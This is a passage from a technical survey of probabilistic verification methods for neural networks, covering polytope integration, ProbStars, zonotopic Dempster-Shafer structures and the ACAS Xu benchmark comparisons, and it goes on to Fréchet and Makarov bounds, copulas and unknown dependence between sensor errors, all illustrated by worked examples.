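| Active neurons | y₂ | Area | Area where y₂ ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| only h₁ | a − b | 1 | 0.75 |
| only h₂ | a + b | 1 | 0.75 |
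| both | 2a | 3 | 0.25 |
| total | | 8 | 4.75 |

So F(1) = 4.75/8, or about 0.594. In general, the algorithm cuts each polytope at the threshold and divides what remains into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. If the density is a polynomial on each simplex, a known formula gives its integral exactly.

Other activation functions, such as tanh, need an enclosure:

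1. Interval arithmetic finds the range of values that enters each neuron.
2. The algorithm divides this range into segments on which the activation function bends only one way. Where the curve bends upwards, chords lie above it and tangents below. Where it bends downwards, the roles are reversed.
3. Any such chain of straight pieces is a sum of ReLUs, so the chains combine into two ReLU networks, one always below the original and one always above.
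4. If the density φ is not a polynomial, the algorithm encloses it between two simpler densities, φ₋ and φ₊.

Let Y₋ and Y₊ be the two enclosing networks. Y₋ is at most t whenever the original output is, so it yields the upper bound on F:

∫ φ₋ over {Y₊ ≤ t} ≤ F(t) ≤ ∫ φ₊ over {Y₋ ≤ t}.

CROWN also encloses activation functions between lines, but it uses only one line on each side. The method described here lets the user add segments until the gap is as small as required. On a flower classifier with three layers of 12 tanh neurons, ten segments per bend made the enclosing networks almost indistinguishable from the original.

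Kofnov and colleagues prove that both bounds converge to F(t) wherever F is continuous. But the bounds may never meet at a value that the output takes with positive probability, because a tiny error in enclosing the network can move all of that probability across the threshold.

The experiments are small. On a diabetes data set, a ReLU network with layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons had one noisy input, and the gap between the bounds averaged 0.013. On flower and wine classifiers with one to three uncertain inputs, the average gap ranged from about 0.0001 to 0.076. Kofnov and colleagues also estimated F from 100 million samples, and for the flower and wine classifiers the estimate fell outside the proved bounds at 4% to 17% of the points checked.

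These misses confirm that an estimate is not a bound, but an engineer would rarely notice the difference. An estimate from so many samples has a typical error of at most 0.00005, and the misses occur largely where F is nearly flat and the two bounds almost coincide.

The number of polytopes is a more serious limit, since it can grow like the layer width raised to the power of the number of inputs times the number of layers. The tests had at most three random inputs, and Kofnov and colleagues leave larger networks to future work.

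### ProbStars and ellipsoids

ProbStars use the same linear pieces but assume Gaussian inputs. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) defines a ProbStar by a centre c, a matrix V, a Gaussian vector α and linear constraints Cα ≤ d. The ProbStar represents the points c + Vα for which Cα ≤ d, and its probability is the probability that α meets these constraints.

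A linear layer changes only c and V, so this step is exact. When a neuron's input can have either sign, the algorithm splits the star in two and adds the matching constraint to each half, which is also exact. In the example network, one starting star becomes four, one for each row of the table above. Adding the constraint y₂ ≥ 2 to the star with both neurons active leaves the inputs for which a is between 1 and 2.

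The last step is to find the Gaussian probability of a polytope, which software estimates numerically. *StarV* (Tran, Choi and colleagues) describes a tool with an "exact" mode, which follows every split, and an approximate mode, which drops stars whose probability is below a chosen threshold. The dropped stars might or might not violate the property, so the upper bound exceeds the lower bound by their total probability. In both modes, the numerical estimate has no proven error bound, and on one test of ACAS Xu property 3 the "exact" value falls outside the approximate interval.

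StarV can also analyze a controller and a linear physical system together over a limited number of time steps. This lets a user ask how likely a braking system is to violate a condition at any point in that time, rather than asking about a single output.

Tran and colleagues also summarise a method by Fazlyab and colleagues that tracks an ellipsoid. It starts from an ellipsoid that contains the Gaussian input with a known probability. For two inputs and a radius of three standard deviations, this probability is 0.989. The method then replaces each ReLU with linear and quadratic constraints. For instance, h = max(0, s) holds exactly when

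h ≥ 0, h ≥ s and h(h − s) = 0.

Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, finds an ellipsoid that contains every output these constraints allow. The output lies in this ellipsoid with probability at least 0.989. The input region's probability is exact, but the ellipsoid overestimates the set of possible outputs. Like any proof based on a single region of known probability, the result does not describe how the outputs are distributed inside the ellipsoid.

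### Intervals that carry probability

Hoeffding's bound holds for any independent, symmetric errors within given limits, but the other methods described so far need a single known input distribution. When the engineer has only p-boxes, she can convert each one into a Dempster-Shafer structure, a list of intervals that each have a probability mass, and carry the intervals through the network. Goubault and colleagues develop this method for ReLU networks.

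Take two intervals for each input of the example network and assume that the inputs are independent. The sum a + b then gets one interval for every pair, and the masses multiply. ReLU acts on the two ends of each interval:

| a | b | a + b | h₂ = max(0, a + b) | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−2, 0] | [−1, 0] | [−3, 0] | [0, 0] | 1/4 |
| [−2, 0] | [0, 1] | [−2, 1] | [0, 1] | 1/4 |
| [0, 2] | [−1, 0] | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] | 1/4 |
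| [0, 2] | [0, 1] | [0, 3] | [0, 3] | 1/4 |

Adding two inputs with 100 intervals each produces 10,000 intervals, so the program merges intervals after each operation to keep their number fixed. Merging makes the bounds less precise but keeps them sound.

The other hidden neuron, h₁ = max(0, a − b), gets the same four intervals. The problem arises when the second layer adds h₁ and h₂. The two neurons are not independent, so multiplying their masses would be wrong. As in plain interval arithmetic, neither neuron's list records which values of a and b produced its intervals. To keep the bounds sound, the calculation therefore has to allow every possible dependence between h₁ and h₂, even though a and b are independent.

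Finer intervals cannot remove this loss, even if they give the distributions of h₁ and h₂ exactly. Like the example unit, each neuron reaches 1 with probability 1/4 and 2 with probability 1/16. If h₂ reaches 2, so does y₂, so the probability that y₂ reaches 2 is at least 1/16. It is at most 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, because y₂ can reach 2 only if at least one of the two neurons reaches 1. Each bound is attained by some joint distribution of h₁ and h₂, so the interval [0.0625, 0.5] is the tightest that these two distributions allow. Goubault and colleagues obtain [0.05, 0.52] with 100 intervals per input and [0.062, 0.502] with 1,000.

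### Zonotopes that carry probability

A zonotope keeps the link between the two neurons through its shared terms. If a ReLU's input s has limits l < 0 < u, the output becomes

h = λs − λl/2 − (λl/2)ε, with λ = u/(u − l),

where ε is a new symbol that may take any value from −1 to 1.

One option is to use a single zonotope for the whole input rectangle and attach probabilities to a and b afterwards. Both hidden neurons have limits −3 and 3, so λ is 1/2, and the second output becomes

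y₂ = a + 1.5 + 0.75ε₁ + 0.75ε₂.

The errors b cancel, which they could not do in interval arithmetic. But we don't know how ε₁ and ε₂ are distributed within [−1, 1], so y₂ could be anywhere from a to a + 3. The probability that y₂ reaches 2 is therefore bounded only between 0 and 0.75, however finely we divide the inputs.

The better option is to pair the intervals at the start. Each pair forms a small input box whose mass is the product of the two masses, and the program sends a separate zonotope through the network for each box. Goubault and colleagues call the result a zonotopic Dempster-Shafer structure. With two intervals per input there are four boxes. For the one with a in [0, 2] and b in [0, 1], only h₁ is unstable, and

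y₂ = (5/3)a + (1/3)b + 1/3 + (1/3)ε,

which ranges from 0 to about 4.33. This box might contain the event, and so might its mirror image with negative b. In the other two boxes y₂ stays at or below 1. The probability is therefore between 0 and 0.5.

The reported results for all three approaches, with independent uniform inputs, are:

| Intervals per input | Intervals throughout | One zonotope | One zonotope per box |
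|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 0.5] |
| 10 | [0, 0.7] | [0, 0.8] | [0.2, 0.3] |
| 100 | [0.05, 0.52] | [0, 0.76] | [0.25, 0.26] |
| 1,000 | [0.062, 0.502] | [0, 0.751] | [0.25, 0.251] |

Only the bounds in the last column approach the true value of 0.25. With 100 intervals per input, 25 columns of boxes have a at or above 1. Both neurons are active there, so the zonotopes are exact and prove that the event occurs on boxes with a total probability of 0.25. The column with a between 0.96 and 1 touches the threshold at its edge, which adds 0.01 to the upper bound. The run took 0.026 seconds, compared with 0.022 for plain intervals.

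This is essentially the regular grid from the discussion of branch and bound, with zonotopes as the range verifier. Unlike branch and bound, it doesn't concentrate its boxes near the boundary. But the same zonotopes bound the distribution of every output, and the method accepts p-boxes, whose intervals may overlap.

Suppose the engineer has 1,000 readings of a, a quarter of them at or above 1. The 95% band from those readings puts the probability that a reaches 1 between 0.207 and 0.293. The same limits apply to the event that y₂ reaches 2, so only more readings can make the interval narrower than 0.086, however many zonotopes are used.

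Goubault and colleagues also tried keeping the intervals and recording the neurons' joint masses, which requires knowing the dependence between the inputs. On the same test, this method gives [0.23, 0.27] with 100 intervals per input, nearly as good as the zonotopes. It extends easily to smooth increasing activation functions, and they applied it to sigmoid networks that imitate the braking decisions of the European Train Control System. ReLU is harder to handle because it maps all negative values to 0, where the method must merge the intervals. For bell-shaped errors and 1,000 intervals, the method gives [0.064, 0.093], while the zonotopes give [0.066, 0.067].

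In the bell-shaped case, "a Gaussian limited to a range" can mean cutting off the tails and rescaling the rest of the curve, or moving the tails onto the limits. The reported figures fit the second model. The zonotopic run with 1,000 intervals puts the probability that the first output, y₁, is at most −2 between 0.00006 and 0.00011. Since y₁ reaches −2 only when b is exactly 1, the first model would make that probability zero. Under the second, if each standard deviation is a third of the limit, b equals 1 with probability 0.00135 and a is at least 1 with probability 0.0668. The product is 0.00009, which is inside the reported interval. A sensor that saturates piles up readings at its limits, so the engineer should check which model matches her sensor.

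### The comparison on ACAS Xu

Property 2 of the ACAS Xu benchmark forbids the score for "clear of conflict" to be the highest of the five outputs in a certain input region. Goubault and colleagues bounded the probability of violating it on nine networks, with independent Gaussian inputs limited to the region. They divided the five inputs into 5, 80, 50, 6 and 5 intervals, which makes 600,000 zonotopes per network. For comparison they took the published ProbStar results, where the approximate mode drops stars with a probability below 10⁻⁵:

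| Network | Zonotopic structures | ProbStars, approximate | ProbStars, "exact" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 0.00% to 2.00%, 46 s | 0.00% to 5.28%, 207 s | 0.002% |
| 2-2 | 0.42% to 8.09%, 48 s | 1.95% to 9.40%, 299 s | 3.54% |
| 2-9 | 0.00% to 7.75%, 51 s | 0.03% to 10.70%, 505 s | 0.10% |
| 3-1 | 1.65% to 8.79%, 44 s | 3.05% to 7.26%, 203 s | 4.45% |
| 3-6 | 1.67% to 11.11%, 52 s | 2.08% to 10.69%, 452 s | 3.36% |
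| 3-7 | 0.01% to 13.61%, 44 s | 0.23% to 7.50%, 331 s | 0.40% |
| 4-1 | 0.00% to 5.35%, 41 s | 0.10% to 7.16%, 305 s | 0.23% |
| 4-7 | 1.29% to 10.56%, 44 s | 2.08% to 10.81%, 419 s | 4.10% |
| 5-3 | 0.00% to 3.94%, 40 s | 0.00% to 3.26%, 140 s | below 0.001% |

The zonotopic intervals are narrower than the ProbStar intervals on three networks (1-6, 2-9 and 4-1) and wider on the other six. On average they are 7.4 percentage points wide, against 7.0 for ProbStars. Computing them took 3.5 to 10 times less time, and the real advantage is probably larger because the ProbStar runs were timed on a slightly stronger computer with up to eight cores. When Goubault and colleagues repeated some of those runs on their own machine, they took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long with four or eight cores and 7 to 10 times as long with one.

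A more important difference than speed is that the zonotopic intervals are proved for exact arithmetic, whereas the ProbStar intervals depend on estimated Gaussian probabilities. All nine "exact" estimates fall inside both sets of intervals, so the two methods agree on this property.

For rare failures, neither method gives a bound close to the estimated failure rate. On network 1-6, the zonotopic upper bound is about a thousand times the estimate, and neither method proves a failure rate below 1% on any of the nine networks. The "exact" mode gives much smaller figures, but these are estimates, and computing them took between 7 and 87 minutes per network.

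The zonotopic grid also needs well-chosen intervals for each input, which Goubault and colleagues picked by hand. On network 1-6, they also tried a simple automatic procedure that starts with one interval per input and refines the inputs that matter most. It stopped after 112 seconds with a bound of 2.76%, somewhat worse than the 2.00% from the manual grid.

On the rocket-landing controller, the zonotopic intervals were narrower than the approximate ProbStar intervals in all four tests. Their lower limit was always zero, and their upper limits ranged from 0.06% to 3.4%. Each zonotopic run took less than 90 seconds, compared with 7 to 37 minutes for ProbStars.

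### Sampling from a p-box

A wide interval can mean that the inputs are poorly known or that the zonotopes are loose, and the interval alone does not show which. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*, Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026) instead sample from the input p-boxes, run the ReLU network on the samples, and use the results to describe the possible output distributions. They prove that samples covering the p-boxes densely enough represent the output uncertainty accurately, and they bound the remaining error.

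Such a result is therefore sound only if the covering is as dense as the theorem requires and the stated interval includes the error bound. If the interval omits the error bound, it may be too narrow, because the worst distribution in the p-box may lie between the sampled ones.

A margin can restore soundness in the example network, whose second output, y₂, changes by at most twice the distance the input moves. Suppose we divide the input rectangle into small cells and run the network at one test point in each, with every input within 0.01 of its cell's test point. If y₂ reaches 2 anywhere in a cell, it is at least 1.98 at the test point. The total probability of the cells whose test points give at least 1.98 is therefore a sound upper bound on the probability that y₂ reaches 2. For uniform errors and very small cells, lowering the threshold to 1.98 raises the probability only from 0.25 to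 about 0.2525. A network whose output changes faster needs a larger margin or smaller cells.

Chwiałkowski and colleagues used their method on ACAS Xu both as a verifier and to partly assess how conservative the zonotopic bounds are. Even a single distribution helps with that assessment. If the engineer finds one in her p-box under which the network fails 5% of the time, no sound upper bound on the failure probability for that p-box can be below 5%. If the zonotopic upper bound is 6%, better propagation can lower it by at most one percentage point, and lowering it further requires better knowledge of the inputs.

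## What unknown dependence between inputs leaves open

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that the two sensor errors are independent. Suppose instead that the engineer has tested the sensors only separately. She knows that a is uniform on [−2, 2] and b is uniform on [−1, 1], but not how they depend on each other. Her tests are consistent with infinitely many joint distributions, called couplings of the two marginals. The probability that a + b reaches 2 depends on the coupling, so at best she can find an interval that holds for every coupling.

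### Bounds for two events

Let A and B be events with probabilities p and q. Whatever their dependence,

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(p, q),

max(p, q) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, p + q).

These are the Fréchet bounds. The event "A and B" is contained in both A and B, so its probability is at most the smaller of p and q. Since P(A or B) = p + q − P(A and B) and no probability exceeds 1, P(A and B) is at least p + q − 1. Substituting these limits into the same identity gives the second line.

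For example, suppose two backup alarms each fail on 1% of demands. From these rates alone, they could fail together on anywhere from 0 to 1% of demands. Assuming independence gives 0.01%, which is a hundred times too low if the alarms always fail together because of a shared cable.

### Copulas and Sklar's theorem

A copula separates the dependence from the marginals. To find it, replace each error by its percentile. With F and G as the cumulative distribution functions of a and b, let u = F(a) and v = G(b). In the example unit, u = (a + 2)/4 and v = (b + 1)/2. Each percentile is uniform on [0, 1], so all that remains is how the two vary together. The copula is their joint distribution function,

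C(u₀, v₀) = P(u ≤ u₀ and v ≤ v₀).

Sklar's theorem, from 1959, states that every joint distribution function H has the form

H(x, y) = C(F(x), G(y))

for some copula C. If F and G are continuous, the proof is short. The events a ≤ x and F(a) ≤ F(x) differ at most by an event of probability zero, and the same holds for b, so H(x, y) is the probability that u ≤ F(x) and v ≤ G(y). Conversely, any copula can join any two marginals. One draws the percentiles from the copula and converts them back to errors, here by a = 4u − 2 and b = 2v − 1.

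The Fréchet bounds for the events u ≤ u₀ and v ≤ v₀ show that every copula satisfies

max(u₀ + v₀ − 1, 0) ≤ C(u₀, v₀) ≤ min(u₀, v₀).

Both limits are copulas. The upper one describes errors that rise and fall together, with b = a/2, and the lower one describes errors that move in opposite directions, with b = −a/2. The copula for independent errors is u₀v₀, which lies between them.

This is more complicated when a neuron takes a single value with positive probability. If the errors are independent, the hidden neuron h₂ is exactly 0 half of the time, so its distribution function jumps from 0 to 0.5. Several copulas then describe the same joint distribution of h₁ and h₂, because they differ only at values that the distribution functions skip.

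### The largest and smallest probability for a sum

Andrei Kolmogorov asked how much the distribution of a sum can vary when only the marginals are known. As Zhang and Richardson (2024), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, recount, Makarov and Rüschendorf answered the question independently in the early 1980s, and Frank and colleagues gave a proof with copulas in 1987. The answer usually goes by the name of the Makarov bounds. For a threshold t and any number x,

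When the dependence between a and b is unknown, their individual distributions still bound the probability that their sum reaches t, for any real x:

P(a ≥ x) + P(b ≥ t − x) − 1 ≤ P(a + b ≥ t) ≤ P(a ≥ x) + P(b ≥ t − x).

One then picks the x with the highest lower limit and the x with the lowest upper limit.

1. If a + b ≥ t, then a ≥ x or b ≥ t − x, since otherwise the sum would be below t. The Fréchet bound for "or" gives the upper limit.
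2. If a ≥ x and b ≥ t − x, then a + b ≥ t. The Fréchet bound for "and" gives the lower limit.

For the example unit, t is 2. The best x for the upper limit is 1, because a reaches 1 with probability 0.25 and b reaches 1 with probability 0. No x gives a lower limit above 0, so the best lower limit is 0. The probability that z reaches 2 is therefore between 0 and 0.25. Verifying the region a < 1 gave the same upper limit earlier.

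No better upper limit exists, because one coupling reaches it. When a is at least 1, write a = 1 + t with t between 0 and 1, and let b = 1 − t/2. The sum is then 2 + t/2, which is at least 2. These values of a have total probability 1/4, and so do the values of b paired with them, which run from 1/2 to 1. For all other values of a, let b = a/2, which fills the rest of b's range evenly.

| Coupling | Correlation | Probability that z reaches 2 |
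|---|---|---|
| b = −a/2 | −1 | 0 |
| b = 1 − \|a\| | 0 | 0 |
| a and b independent | 0 | 0.0625 |
| b = \|a\| − 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| b = a/2 | 1 | 0.167 |
| b = (3 − a)/2 if a ≥ 1, otherwise b = a/2 | 0.97 | 0.25 |

An engineer who tests "the worst case" by assuming perfectly correlated errors gets 1/6, which is a third below the highest possible probability. Setting b = a/2 pairs the largest values of b with readings where a is already close to 2 and a smaller b would be enough. The worst coupling instead pairs them with readings where a is barely above 1 and a large b is needed.

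The ratio of the worst-case failure probability to the probability under independence grows as failures become rarer. For any limit t between 1 and 3, the probability that z reaches t is (3 − t)²/16 if the inputs are independent and at most (3 − t)/4 whatever their dependence. At t = 2.9 these values are 0.000625 and 0.025, a factor of 40.

The worst coupling depends on the threshold. If a single coupling reached the bound (3 − t)/4 at every t from −1 to 3, the sum would be uniform on [−1, 3] and its average would be 1. But the average of a + b is 0 under every coupling. A p-box built from the Makarov bounds therefore contains distributions that no coupling produces. Zhang and Richardson call a bound uniformly sharp if one joint distribution reaches it at all thresholds, and pointwise best possible if no tighter bound holds at any single threshold. The Makarov bounds are always pointwise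 best possible, but this example shows that they are not always uniformly sharp.

Sometimes no coupling attains a bound, even though the bound cannot be improved. Suppose two errors x and y are both uniform on [0, 1]. The Makarov lower bound on the probability that their sum is at most 1 is 0. No coupling attains this bound, because the sum has mean 1 and so cannot always exceed 1. But if y = 1 − x + ε when x ≥ ε, and y = ε − x otherwise, the sum exceeds 1 with probability 1 − ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, no lower bound greater than 0 holds for every coupling.

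*Probabilistic arithmetic. I* (Downs and Williamson, 1990) gives numerical methods for such bounds and extends them to differences, products and quotients. Zhang and Richardson found that one of its bounds for differences is valid but not the tightest possible when the distributions put positive probability on single values. This case arises in ReLU networks. The example network's first output is h₁ − h₂, and both neurons can equal 0 with positive probability.

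The marginals may be slightly wrong as well. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk in Marginal Problems via Optimal Transport* extends the Makarov bounds to marginals known only within a Wasserstein distance, and the 2023 paper calls the result distributionally robust Makarov bounds. Suppose the true distribution of a is within a distance of 0.01 of the uniform one. To make z reach 2 with probability p, one pairs the top share p of each error in reverse order and raises a wherever the sum falls short. The shortfall, averaged over all readings, is (4p − 1)²/4. Setting this equal to 0.01 gives p = 0.30, so allowing a distance of 0.01 raises the maximum probability from 0.25 to 0.30.

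### Why a correlation is not enough

Knowing that the errors are uncorrelated does not narrow the interval [0, 0.25] at all. In the table, b = 1 − |a| already has correlation 0 and probability 0. For the other end, two further couplings reach 0.25:

- b = (3 − a)/2 if a ≥ 1, and b = −(a + 1)/2 otherwise. The correlation is 0.125.
- b = 2 − a if a ≥ 1, b = −1 − a if a < −1, and b = −(a + 1)/2 in between. The correlation is −0.1875.

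Suppose the errors follow the first rule on a random 60% of readings and the second rule on the other 40%. Both marginals stay uniform, and z still reaches 2 with probability 0.25. Because the means and variances are the same under both rules, the correlation of the mixture is the weighted average 0.6 × 0.125 − 0.4 × 0.1875 = 0. Mixing this distribution with b = 1 − |a| in different proportions can make the probability that z reaches 2 any value from 0 to 0.25, while the correlation stays 0.

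Any measured correlation between −0.18 and 0.75 is just as uninformative, because the probability that z reaches 2 can still be anywhere from 0 to 0.25. If b = a/2 for negative a and b = 1 − a/2 otherwise, the correlation is 0.75 and the probability is 0. Mixing this coupling with b = −a/2 gives probability 0 at any correlation from −1 to 0.75. Mixtures of the couplings above give probability 0.25 at any correlation from −0.18 to 0.97.

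A correlation does determine the answer if the engineer also assumes that the errors are jointly Gaussian, but this assumption excludes the worst couplings. For example, the probability that two standard Gaussian errors sum to at least 4 is 0.0023 if they are independent. If they are jointly Gaussian, it is at most 0.0228, which occurs at correlation 1. Some coupling of the same two marginals reaches the Makarov upper limit of 0.0455. This limit is twice the jointly Gaussian maximum for every positive threshold. *Explicit Bounds for the Distribution Function of the Sum* (2011) derives explicit bounds for sums of dependent Gaussian variables and plots them alongside results from the jointly Gaussian model and the Clayton and Gumbel copulas.

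### Sharp intervals and loose ones

An interval is sharp if no narrower one holds for every distribution that fits what the engineer knows. For the example unit with known marginals and unknown dependence, [0, 0.25] is sharp, so neither a better verifier nor a longer run can narrow it.

In the grid from the section on branch and bound, independence gave each cell a known probability. Without it, the cell probabilities become unknowns m_ij, where i numbers the columns and j the rows. They must be non-negative, each column must add up to the known probability that a falls in it, and each row must add up to the known probability that b falls in it. The upper limit is the largest possible total over all cells where z might reach 2, and the lower limit is the smallest possible total over the cells where it certainly does. Finding each limit is a linear programme, a standard optimisation problem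 with a linear objective and linear constraints.

| Cells | Bounds if a and b are independent | Bounds for any dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | [0, 0.125] | [0, 0.25] |
| 64 | [0.031, 0.094] | [0, 0.25] |
| 256 | [0.047, 0.078] | [0, 0.25] |

Smaller cells keep narrowing the interval when a and b are independent, but when their dependence is unknown, the coarsest grid already gives the narrowest valid interval. Only information about how a and b vary together can narrow it further.

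But an interval can be wide even when the dependence between inputs does not affect the probability. The second output of the example network, y₂, reaches 2 exactly when a reaches 1, so the probability that y₂ reaches 2 depends only on the distribution of a. If the errors are Gaussian with standard deviations of a third of their limits, this probability is about 0.067 however the inputs depend on each other. Goubault and Putot (2024), in *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks*, report an interval of [0, 0.59] when they propagate lists of intervals without assuming independence. The same method gives [0, 0.2] with independent inputs.

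Using more intervals would hardly help. For y₂ to reach 2, at least one hidden neuron has to reach 1. By the Makarov bounds, each does so with probability at most 0.293. The method adds these two worst cases, which total about 0.585, even though they cannot both occur. The neuron h₂ = max(0, a + b) is most likely to be large when a and b are high together, but then h₁ = max(0, a − b) tends to be small. The separate interval lists do not record this conflict. For uniform errors, the worst-case probability for each neuron is 0.5, so the interval becomes [0, 1], although the true value is 0.25 under any dependence.

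A method that keeps the link between the neurons avoids the problem. The single zonotope in the previous section put y₂ between a and a + 3. Neither limit involves b, so the resulting bound of about 0.75 for uniform errors holds for any dependence between a and b. The finer method, with one zonotope per box, formally requires independent inputs. But with 100 intervals per input, its bounds came from 25 proved columns of boxes and one undecided column. Each column has probability 0.01 however that probability is spread over b, so the interval [0.25, 0.26] is also valid under any dependence.

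One can test whether an interval is sharp by searching for a coupling with a high failure rate. The search takes 1,000 equally likely values of each input, pairs them up, runs the network on the pairs, and swaps partners to make failures more frequent. Every pairing is a possible coupling, apart from the error of using only 1,000 values. If the search finds a failure rate of 0.24 and the verifier's upper limit is 0.25, a better verifier could lower that limit by only about 0.01. If the highest rate found is 0.07 and the upper limit is 0.59, the verifier is probably loose and a better one is worth trying.

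### Many inputs

The Fréchet bounds extend to any number of events. The union bound says that the probability that at least one of them occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. The resulting guarantee is often only slightly weaker than the one independence would give. For example, the five Gaussian inputs considered earlier each stay within three standard deviations of their mean with probability 0.9973. All five do so with probability 0.9866 if they are independent, and with probability at least 1 − 5 × 0.0027 = 0.9865 under any dependence. Even with 784 inputs, the box that extends 4.3 standard deviations in each direction still contains all of them with probability at least 0.987.

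The ball of radius 29.6 looked better than the box for some networks, but its probability of containing the input depends much more on independence. That probability is 0.987 if the inputs are independent and falls to 0.71 if one disturbance moves all 784 inputs equally. For arbitrary dependence, Markov's inequality applied to the squared distance guarantees only about 0.1.

For sums of many inputs, the union bound can be useless. Suppose a network adds 784 inputs, each uniform on [−1, 1], and fails when the sum reaches 392. Failure requires at least one input to reach 0.5, but the union bound on the probability of that is 784 × 0.25 = 196, far above 1. The positive parts of the inputs, max(0, xᵢ), give a better bound. Their sum is at least the sum of the inputs, so it also reaches 392 whenever the network fails. Each positive part has mean 1/4, so their sum has mean 196 under any dependence.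 By Markov's inequality, the failure probability is at most 196/392 = 0.5.

This limit is sharp. Suppose we toss a fair coin for each reading. On heads, we arrange the inputs in pairs, draw one member of each pair uniformly from [0, 1], and set the other to 1 minus the first, so the 392 pairs add up to exactly 392. On tails, we draw every input uniformly from [−1, 0]. Each input is then uniform on [−1, 1] overall, and the network fails with probability 1/2. The failure probability was less than 10⁻⁴² for independent inputs and 1/4 when all inputs were equal.

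All these upper limits come from the same idea. Suppose that functions f₁, …, fₙ, each of a single input and never negative, satisfy

f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ) ≥ 1 for every input on which the network fails.

Then the failure probability is at most the sum of the averages of the fᵢ, and each average depends on only one marginal. For the example unit, f₁ can be 1 when a ≥ 1 and 0 otherwise, with f₂ = 0. For the sum of 784 inputs, fᵢ can be max(0, xᵢ)/392. These last functions are small ReLU networks, so an ordinary range verifier can check the condition by proving that every input either satisfies the property or makes the sum of the fᵢ at least 1. The engineer has to guess good functions, but a bad guess only makes the bound looser.

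The linear programme also extends to more inputs. With five inputs of ten intervals each, it has 100,000 unknown cell probabilities and 50 known totals. Ordinary solvers can still handle the ACAS Xu grid of the previous section, which has 600,000 boxes and 146 totals. Solving the programme for that grid would turn the zonotope results into bounds for arbitrary dependence without running the verifier again. Each additional input with ten intervals multiplies the number of unknowns by ten, so this approach is impractical for images.

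There is probably no algorithm that finds the sharp interval efficiently in every case. Kreinovich and Ferson proved in 2006 that computing the best possible bounds for a sum of several variables is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that have no known fast solution. To see where the difficulty comes from, let each input be 1 or −1 with probability 1/2, and let a neuron compute the weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ with positive whole-number weights. The problem is to find the highest probability that the sum reaches 0 under any dependence between the inputs.

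- If the weights split into two groups with equal totals, give one group the value 1 and the other −1, and flip all the signs on a random half of the readings. Each input still has the right marginal, and the sum is always 0. The maximum probability is 1.
- If the sum is at least 0 on every reading, it must always be exactly 0, because its average is 0. The signs of any one reading then split the weights into two groups with equal totals.

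The maximum is therefore 1 exactly when such a split exists, and deciding whether one exists is a classic NP-hard problem. Weights of 1, 2 and 3 give a maximum of 1, since 1 + 2 = 3. Changing the 3 to a 4 lowers the maximum to 1/2, because 4 is larger than 1 + 2 and so the sign attached to it decides the sign of the sum. The argument applies to exact answers with large weights, so it does not rule out nearly sharp bounds that are quick to compute.

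### What partial knowledge gains

The engineer rarely knows nothing about the dependence. A wiring diagram, a physical argument or a short joint recording may exclude the worst couplings.

An analyst may know that groups of inputs are independent of each other without knowing the dependence within each group. Suppose a plant has four alarms, each of which fails on 1% of demands, and an accident needs all four to fail. With unknown dependence, the probability of an accident is at most 1%. If two alarms run on one power supply and two on another, and the supplies are independent, each pair fails together at most 1% of the time, so the probability is at most 0.01%. Full independence would give one in a hundred million, but that figure also requires the two alarms on each supply to fail independently.

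Sometimes physics tells her the direction of the dependence. Call two errors positively dependent if

P(a ≥ x and b ≥ y) ≥ P(a ≥ x) · P(b ≥ y) for all x and y,

and negatively dependent if the inequality always goes the other way. In the example unit, z reaches 2 whenever a and b are at least 1.5 and 0.5. Under positive dependence this has probability at least 1/8 × 1/4, so the lower limit rises from 0 to 1/32. The upper limit stays at 0.25, which some positively dependent couplings still reach.

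Negative dependence helps more with the upper limit. Since a never exceeds 2 and b never exceeds 1, z can reach 2 only if a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 0. Under negative dependence, this has probability at most 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.125. Negative correlation alone does not justify this bound, since one of the couplings above has correlation −0.1875 and gives a probability of 0.25.

A single joint probability can be more useful than a correlation. If the engineer can establish that a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 0 occur together at most 10% of the time, then z reaches 2 at most 10% of the time. She needs joint recordings for this, but only has to count how often the two errors together fall in the region where failures happen.

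A fully known copula removes the ignorance about dependence altogether. Gray and colleagues divide each input's percentiles into intervals and give every cell the probability

C(u₂, v₂) − C(u₁, v₂) − C(u₂, v₁) + C(u₁, v₁),

where the cell runs from u₁ to u₂ and from v₁ to v₂. In one of their examples, a Gaussian copula with correlation −0.8 joins two inputs cut into five and three equally likely intervals. The cell that combines the lowest interval of the first input with the highest of the second has probability 0.167, and the cell that combines the two lowest has 0.002. Under independence both would have 0.067.

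Goubault and colleagues start from such cell probabilities in their method that records the neurons' joint masses. When the inputs are known to be independent, with uniform errors and 1,000 intervals per input, the method bounds the probability that y₂ reaches 2 between 0.248 and 0.252, compared with between 0.062 and 0.502 for separate interval lists.

### Propagating bounds on the copula

An engineer may have partial knowledge of the copula, in the form of a lower and an upper bound. Such a pair of bounds is called an imprecise copula. The propagation method that Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot published in 2026 accepts an imprecise copula together with a p-box for each input.

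1. Cut each input into intervals and form all their combinations. Bound the probability of each cell by putting the lower and upper copula bounds into the four-term formula. The lower limit uses the lower copula bound where the formula adds and the upper bound where it subtracts. The upper limit does the reverse.
2. For each neuron, compute its weighted sum on every cell by interval arithmetic, and record which cell produced which interval.
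3. Use this record to bound the copula of the neurons. The joint probability that all neurons lie at or below given levels is at least the total of the lower limits of the cells that satisfy this. It is also at least 1 minus the total of the upper limits of the other cells. The method takes the larger of the two, and finds the upper bound in the same way.
4. Apply the activation function to the ends of each interval. For ReLU, merge all the intervals that start at or below 0 into one, because their values may all end up in the lump at 0.
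5. Repeat for the next layer, and read the probability of the property from the final intervals.

For the third step, suppose the lower limits of the cells inside total 0.3 and the upper limits of the cells outside total 0.6. At most 0.6 of the probability can then lie outside, so the joint probability is at least 0.4. The final bounds can cover several conditions on the outputs at once.

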